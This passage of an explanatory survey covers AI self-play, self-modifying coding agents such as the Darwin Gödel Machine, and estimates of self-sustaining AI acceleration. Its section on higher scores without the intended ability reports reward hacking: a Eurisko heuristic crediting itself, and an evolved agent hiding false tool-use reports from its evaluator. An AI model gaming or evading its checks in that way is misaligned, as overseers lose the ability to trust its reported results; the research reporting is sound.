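2. A computer runs the program twice. It rejects the program if it fails, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
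3. The model then attempts an exercise with one part missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The computer checks the answer by running code.
5. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, updates the model in both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, but it earns nothing for an exercise the solver always or never gets right. An exercise that the solver gets right once in ten attempts earns the proposer 0.9. After the solver has learned to get it right nine times in ten, the same exercise earns the proposer 0.1. The formula stays the same, but the proposer has to find harder exercises to keep earning as much.

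*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the computer's check with agreement among a model's own answers. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct, even if it is wrong. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers match. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

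Both groups tested their models on problems from outside the training loop. These are average scores, in per cent:

| System and starting model | Wrote its own | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Python exercises | Programming | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Python exercises | Mathematics | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 4B | Mathematics questions | Mathematics | 42.6 | 49.9 |
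| R-Zero, Qwen3 4B | Mathematics questions | General reasoning | 26.3 | 31.2 |

The improvement carried over from code to mathematics and from mathematics to general reasoning, which is more direct evidence of general capability than anything in hide-and-seek. But these models had already learned from huge amounts of human writing, and "zero data" refers only to the later training. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, a close relative of the coding model, scored 37.0 in mathematics without any self-play. Some models of the same size that other groups trained on human-written problems scored above 40. Part of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from using what the model already knew better.

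It's also unclear how much the moving test contributed. Absolute Zero raised the overall score of the general Qwen2.5 7B model from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solver, not the proposer, still raised it to 45.4, four fifths of the gain. In R-Zero, using an untrained Challenger produced about two thirds of the full mathematics gain with an 8-billion-parameter model, but only a third with the 4-billion-parameter one.

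### Plateaus and collapses

The improvement often doesn't last. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues' smallest coding model, with 3 billion parameters, seemed to stop improving on tasks like its own exercises after about 200 training steps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models continued to improve. In R-Zero, performance eventually fell at every size tested. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did best after one round. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds, then lost about 2.5 points in mathematics in the fourth.

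One likely reason is that the Solver was learning from more and more wrong answers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to check the answers that R-Zero had counted as correct. GPT-4o marked 79% of them correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The harder questions meant to improve the Solver also made its majority vote less reliable.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and declined from round 9. They report the same pattern in five other methods. To measure how much new material each round contained, they fitted a small language model to the previous round's text and checked how much harder the new round's text was to predict. This *learnable information gain* reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

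The measure resembles the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues, with the small model as the observer. Its weakness is similar to that of novelty without learnability, because meaningless text would also be hard to predict. Wang and colleagues use the measure to give more weight to unfamiliar samples and to stop training when the gain has stayed low for two rounds. Stopping avoids the decline but doesn't produce further capabilities.

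*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested what keeps self-play stable. A model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. The researchers switched off the filter that rejects faulty and unpredictable programs, and separately changed how they rewarded the solver. In some runs, they rewarded it for matching the real output. In others, the reward rose with how often its 16 answers agreed, so if all 16 were "7", each earned full marks even if the right answer was 12. The researchers repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language in which every program has one definite output.

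| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Real output | Below 0.01 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Below 0.01 | 0.18–0.38 |

Without the filter, the Python model began to write programs whose output depended on accidents, such as the order in which the computer listed a set. The solver can learn nothing about such programs, even from a reward based on their real output. With the agreement reward, the solver could also earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell to almost nothing. An outside check on the exercises therefore mattered more than the choice of reward. Admitting 5% of the faulty programs was enough to make the solver's reward diverge from its real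 accuracy during training, although accuracy on the separate tests held up until the share was much higher.

The filter prevented collapse, but Pu and colleagues report that even stable runs reached a ceiling, which they attribute to the proposer's limited ability to generate new problems. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the model's outputs became less varied during Absolute Zero training, and did so faster when the proposer was also learning. Reinforcement learning can use up the variation it works on, as selection can in a population without new mutations.

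Newer systems extend the method to other kinds of task. *Agent0* (2025) adds tool use, *G-Zero* (2026) addresses open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver. When no program can check the answer, a model has to judge it, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) warns that the judge's competence limits the quality of the reward.

### Programs that fight in Core War

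In Core War, a game from 1984, two or more short programs called warriors run in the same circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and each tries to make the others crash. The outcome can be determined exactly. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code or its own. Some warriors scatter crash instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

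In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 mini rewrite warriors, and selected the ones that survived longest and outlived their opponents. In each round, the system evolves a new champion against the champions of all earlier rounds. Within a round, it keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, as other quality-diversity methods do.

For comparison, the researchers ran evolution separately against each of 294 human-written warriors, keeping the opponent fixed throughout each run. Of these human-written warriors, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 28% of them, so most had learned to beat one particular opponent.

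The champions improved over repeated rounds against human warriors they had not trained on. One of the best beat or tied with about 85% of them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a changing opponent, because more rounds also mean more search and more varied opponents. A control run against a large, unchanging panel of warriors would help separate these explanations.

Training against a longer history also reduced cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Champions trained against ten predecessors produced 77% fewer of these cycles than champions trained against only the latest one.

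The champions changed less and less as they improved, partly because the newest opponent makes up half of the field in round two but only a tenth in round ten. That can't explain why champions from separate runs also became more alike in which human warriors they beat. Their code remained as varied as before, so separate runs seem to have produced similar all-round fighters with different code. Kumar and colleagues describe this convergence as weak and visible only across many runs. The experiment shows that self-play can produce skill that works against unfamiliar opponents, but the skill was limited to one game, and fewer new behaviours appeared as it grew.

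### Is reward enough?

Silver, a leader of the AlphaZero project, has defended a much broader claim about simple goals. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. Their case has roughly these steps:

1. A single number, the reward, can represent an agent's goal.
2. In a rich environment, earning a lot of even a simple reward takes many abilities, including perception, memory, language and social skills.
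3. An agent that is good enough at earning the reward will therefore have these abilities, without anybody rewarding them separately.
4. Agents that learn by trial and error could become good enough.
5. Sufficiently powerful agents of this kind could therefore amount to artificial general intelligence.

Their example is an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. It would do better if it could recognise pebbles, find beaches and understand the tides. To collect still more, it might use vehicles, persuade people to help or start a company.

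*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, disputes the first step. They argue that animals and people pursue several goals at once, and that an agent should keep a separate score for each goal. Suppose one plan scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. No weighted average of the two scores ranks the balanced plan highest. With equal weights, for example, it gets 4 and the others get 5.

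Silver and colleagues could reply that a single number can combine the two scores in other ways. Rewarding the lower score, for instance, would favour the balanced plan. But somebody would have to choose that formula in advance, whereas an agent with separate scores could adjust when priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues also consider it too dangerous to build a general intelligence that maximises one number. This is an important objection to the design, but it doesn't refute the second step, because several fixed scores could also require many unrewarded abilities.

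The second step depends on the environment. In a bare room with ten pebbles, the same reward would require an agent to see, move and pick things up, but there would be nothing left to learn after the tenth pebble. The people, vehicles and tides in the example are part of the environment, not the reward. The hide-and-seek agents also went through fewer stages when the layouts were less varied, although the scoring was the same. A simple reward can therefore be enough only if the environment offers enough different ways to earn more of it.

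In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objects that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything and that the paper offers no specific evidence for it. Lecture slides from McGill University, where co-author Doina Precup is a professor, present the paper as a thought experiment. If any ability can count as serving some reward, finding that ability in an animal can't test the hypothesis.

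The fourth step can be tested, and the evidence is mixed. An agent won't necessarily find an ability that would increase its reward. Avida's populations, for example, never evolved EQU when it was the only function rewarded. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee that trial and error would be fast enough to be practical. Their pebble collector has an advantage over Avida's populations, because a slightly better way of finding pebbles immediately brings in a few more. But it would get no reward for learning to read until reading led it to more pebbles.

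## AI systems that rewrite programs, including their own

A system that trains by self-play improves, but people wrote its learning program, which usually stays the same. Other AI systems rewrite programs. In the simplest case, a language model repeatedly revises a program for a given task. A *self-modifying system* revises its own program. If each improvement also made later ones easier to find, such a system might keep gaining abilities under a fixed criterion where other systems stall.

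### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

In 1976 Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using about 250 rules of thumb, or *heuristics*. One was to look at extreme cases, and AM found the prime numbers by looking at numbers with very few divisors. AM could invent new concepts but not new heuristics, and its old ones became less useful as the concepts moved away from those Lenat had started with. Lenat therefore designed his next program, Eurisko, to edit its heuristics too.

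Eurisko's best-known success was in a science-fiction wargame where players design fleets on a fixed budget. Lenat won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982 with fleets Eurisko had helped design. He reviewed its results as it worked and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

Eurisko could change any of its own heuristics, but before long it seldom produced a better one. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why small changes had worked so well in AM. AM's concepts were very short programs in Lisp, a language close to mathematics, so altering one often gave another meaningful concept. Heuristics were much longer, and altering one usually gave nonsense.

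Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system, the *Gödel machine*, that would change itself only if it could prove that the change was worthwhile. His essay *2006* (2007) describes the design. The machine starts with a formal description of its own hardware and software, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a formula for what the user wants, called the utility function. One part of the program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite will increase utility. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, even if this replaces the proof searcher.

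Such a machine has to prove that switching to a rewrite now is better than continuing to search for a better one, so it wouldn't settle for the nearest small gain. *Goedel Machines* therefore describes these rewrites as globally optimal, within the limits of what the machine can prove. But the goal is still fixed, because the user's utility function determines what counts as an improvement.

Proof is impractical for most real changes. For example, nobody can prove that a new testing tool will help a language model write better code, since the tool might make its code worse on some tasks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that researchers could not build a workable version until powerful language models became available. The newer systems test each change instead of proving that it helps.

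### AlphaEvolve

In 2025 Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which language models supply the variation. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs from its database and includes them in a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code.
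4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database and can appear in later prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the language model to mutation and the evaluator to a fitness function. These mutations are far from random, because the model has learned from a huge amount of human code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways AlphaEvolve can keep its database varied. It can divide the programs into partly separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

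AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

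These discoveries rarely help with other problems. A better way to multiply matrices is no use for packing circles into a square, and a person has to write a new evaluator for each new problem. AlphaEvolve's general usefulness comes mainly from the language model, which was general before the search began.

AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, its own underlying language model, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. Ten successive savings of that size would cut it by less than 10%.

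*SEDIMA* (2026) tries to carry experience from one run to the next by giving a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, a lasting memory. Its gains vary widely across programming tasks. With Gemini 3 Pro, one image-filtering program became 185 times faster, while a program for rotating and stretching images didn't get faster with any of the five language models tested. These speed-ups come from the search and the memory together, so they don't show how much the memory contributed.

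Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The criterion stays fixed during a run, but people often change it between runs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For instance, a mathematician might discover that the top-scoring program exploits a rounding error, then tighten the evaluator and start again. The published successes therefore resulted partly from people changing the goal.

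### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied this kind of search to the searching program itself. The system evolves *coding agents*, each consisting of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agents can rewrite that program, but the language model never changes. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

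The system keeps an archive of agents and adds to it in 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a test made of real problems from Python software projects, each round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a child.
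4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent depends on an agent's score α, between 0 and 1, and on its number *n* of working children. The probability of choosing an agent is proportional to

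1/(1 + *e*<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*).

Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 38% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 45% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 18% |

Agent A scores much higher than B, but B is the most likely parent because A has already had four children. Even C has a reasonable chance of being chosen. The archive therefore preserves agents that may lead to better ones but that a search from the best agent alone would ignore.

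After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. OpenHands, an open-source agent that people had designed, solved 51% of the same tasks with the same language model. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, the share of exercises solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

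The evolved agents could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. They tried again if a solution was empty or changed only the test files. They could also produce several solutions and use a language model to choose the best. The first agent could not compare solutions before submitting one, so this counts as a new capability, although human-designed agents already used similar methods.

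Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Some Avida populations went through similar setbacks before evolving EQU.

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for solvability. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that this subset was no longer a good measure of coding ability, because leading models had been trained on some of the problems and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. The comparison between the first and last agents is more reliable than the scores, since both agents used the same model and took the same tests.

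The Polyglot results are another reason for caution. The score rose by 24 points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 tasks used to select agents, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Part of the gain on the 50 tasks was therefore luck or a better fit to those tasks.

### What self-editing and the archive contributed

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues changed them one at a time:

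| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version where the first agent made every edit to the agents' code, later agents couldn't use their improvements to make further edits. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the progress therefore didn't require agents that were better at improving agents. The other 11 points are the best estimate of what self-modification added.

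On SWE-bench, 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. This is more direct evidence that editing improved, though almost half of the full system's changes still left the new agent unable to edit code.

Keeping only the latest agent nearly eliminated progress, because each new agent started with any damage done by the previous edit. Always choosing the best agent worked much better, but not as well as choosing from the whole archive. On Polyglot, however, the difference between 38% and 30% is only four tasks. The full system's success on that benchmark was at least repeatable, with three runs averaging 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

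The versions compared also had different budgets. The full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the versions without self-editing or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Those two might have improved further with another $12,000 each, although the gains of the version without self-editing had already tapered off.

Eighty rounds are too few to tell whether the full system would also have levelled off. Zhang and colleagues leave this question open.

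### Transfer within programming

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the evolved agents' advantages carried over to other language models and benchmarks. They gave the first and the evolved agent the same new model or tasks:

| Agent evolved on | New test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
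| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, did no better than its predecessor with the original tools, but its score roughly tripled with the evolved ones. The original tools had probably limited its performance.

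The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point with either Claude model, compared with 16.5 points with o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results too as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the evidence is weak because many of the changes may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

In another experiment, an agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them. The third question was whether abilities carry over to tasks that weren't part of the criterion. These results show that they do for closely related tasks, but all of the tests involve programming, so the question remains open for other kinds of tasks.

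### Judging agents by their descendants

An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They took the idea of a *clade*, an ancestor and all its descendants, from the biologist Julian Huxley. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system guides its search by a measure of a whole clade's success.

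Suppose every agent attempts 100 tasks. Agent A solves 50, and its two children solve 30 each. Agent B solves 40, and its children solve 48 and 52. Pooling the results gives A's clade a success rate of 37% and B's clade 47%, so B looks like the better parent. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make A almost twice as likely as B to be chosen.

Wang and colleagues' measure is close to Harris's idea of judging a program by its long-run lineage. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), they proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the few descendants produced so far. They reported better coding results than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computing time.

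Other systems let agents learn from more than one parent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a method that picks two agents at a time for their performance and novelty, then pools their code changes, logs and test results. Each agent uses the shared record to decide what to change. A useful discovery can pass between separate lineages this way, somewhat as sex combines mutations from different ancestors.

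### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on testing its agents on the same skill they use to improve themselves, which is writing code. Getting better at the test can therefore make them better at self-improvement. An agent selected for writing poetry would not have this advantage. The agents also can't change the step that analyses failures and proposes the next improvement.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this second restriction. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts, one that performs a task and one that can rewrite both parts. The researchers tested hyperagents on coding, reviewing scientific papers, designing rewards for robots and grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

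Performance improved in all four areas. On Polyglot, the gains were similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although nobody had tailored the new system to coding. On paper reviews and robot rewards, hyperagents did significantly better than the earlier system without special adjustments, and the gains held on tasks kept back for testing.

The modifying part also developed methods that were useful for other tasks. Some hyperagents began keeping lasting notes and tracking which changes had improved performance. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving paper reviews and robot rewards and had them create agents for grading mathematics, a task they had not practised. They did this well, and a control experiment showed that nearly all the benefit came from the modifying part rather than the part that performed the earlier tasks.

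This is better evidence of general capability than the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer from one coding benchmark to another, because the ability to improve agents carried over to a different kind of work. Its scope is still limited, because keeping notes and tracking results are useful in almost any project, and the language model already knew some mathematics. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

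### The parts that stayed fixed

None of these systems could change everything that determined its progress:

| System | What it can rewrite | Language model | Evaluator | Choice of parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program for a given problem | Fixed during a run | Supplied by a person | Fixed rule |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools, instructions and way of working | Fixed | Fixed benchmark | Fixed rule |
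| Huxley-Gödel Machine | An agent's tools, instructions and way of working | Fixed | Fixed benchmark | Fixed rule |
| Hyperagents | All of the above for an agent, and how it proposes changes | Fixed | Fixed tests | Fixed in the main experiments |

The fixed language model matters most to whether these systems keep gaining new capabilities. Better tools can help a model use what it knows, but they don't teach it a subject that was missing from its training. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model limits what their system can achieve. An agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but they left this for later because training is expensive.

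A fixed evaluator also limits how long selection can continue. If two agents solve every task, their scores don't show which is better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules don't allow an agent with a perfect score to become a parent. Such an agent has the highest fitness the test can measure, even if it could still become a much better programmer.

*Hyperagents* includes a preliminary experiment that lets the agents edit the rule for choosing parents. Letting them edit the evaluator would be riskier, because the easiest way to raise a score might be to change how it is calculated.

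### Higher scores without the intended ability

A system can exploit its evaluator even without permission to change it. In an early example from Eurisko, a new heuristic quickly received almost the highest possible rating just by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

Something similar happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its language model sometimes output false reports of having used a tool, and Zhang and colleagues selected agents for how well they prevented this. One agent scored 1.67 points out of 2 and reduced the problem. Another scored the full 2 points after only two modifications, but it had merely changed its code so that the evaluator couldn't detect the false reports.

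The agents in this experiment couldn't see the evaluator's code. The researchers found that agents exploited the evaluator more often when they could see its code, so hiding it helped but didn't solve the problem. The score came from an automatic check rather than a person's opinion, so the objective tests that Harris tentatively favoured don't remove the risk either.

In the main SWE-bench experiment, o1 saw the official tests when it diagnosed a failure, so it could have suggested changes that supplied the right answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the new code by hand and found no sign of this. The transfer to Polyglot is also evidence against such leakage, because answers to SWE-bench problems would be useless there.

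### AI-assisted research at the companies

AI companies also use language models to help build the next generation of models. Unlike in the systems above, researchers set the goals in this work. They choose which problems to work on, replace benchmarks that have become too easy, and may abandon a project because its results look wrong. If AI progress speeds up under these conditions, it may show whether improvements in AI lead to further improvements, but it won't show what selection on a single fixed criterion could achieve.

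The companies use AI much more than they did. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of spending on coding agents for the median researcher. Spending rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day in late August. But spending measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much they discover.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of AI's effect on productivity. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the developer's own report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. All these figures are hard to interpret. A line of code, for example, may be worth very little.

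In tests, the models themselves generally outperform people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on well-defined optimisation problems, but they still fail most of the time at complicated debugging. Progress has been fastest on tasks where a program can easily check the result, which is also the kind of task AlphaEvolve needs.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean anything from AI helping with AI research to AI carrying it out alone. Two members of Cunningham's group say in a note on the research organisation METR's website (2026) that these conflicting definitions have caused much confusion. The paper is therefore about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI is enough to make AI progress speed up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

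In the central loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, which makes research more productive, which yields better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each link as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. From past data, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. They also estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% better. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 = 0.154). They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents launched.

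Suppose somebody discovers a way to make algorithms 10% better. That adds 0.65 points to the index, which makes research about 5.9% more productive and eventually improves algorithms by another 5.9%. The next rounds add 3.4%, 2.0% and 1.2%, and they keep shrinking, so the total gain, including the original 10%, levels off at about 24%. At the threshold, every round would be as large as the one before.

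The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing that goes to coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold is higher than 15%.

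Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak for self-sustaining acceleration now but has been getting stronger. They don't rule out such acceleration in the near future.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all research on software and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 9%, since the simulation assumes a level of automation that nobody has yet achieved. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical, arguing that adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

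Acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI speeds up only one of two necessary parts of training. Suppose each part takes 50 hours. Making one part ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Making it a thousand times faster still leaves just over 50 hours, because the other part takes 50 on its own. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other part too.

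The loop also does not require general capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. AI could therefore improve rapidly at making AI training more efficient but much more slowly at work such as running a business, perhaps because there is too little data to learn it from.
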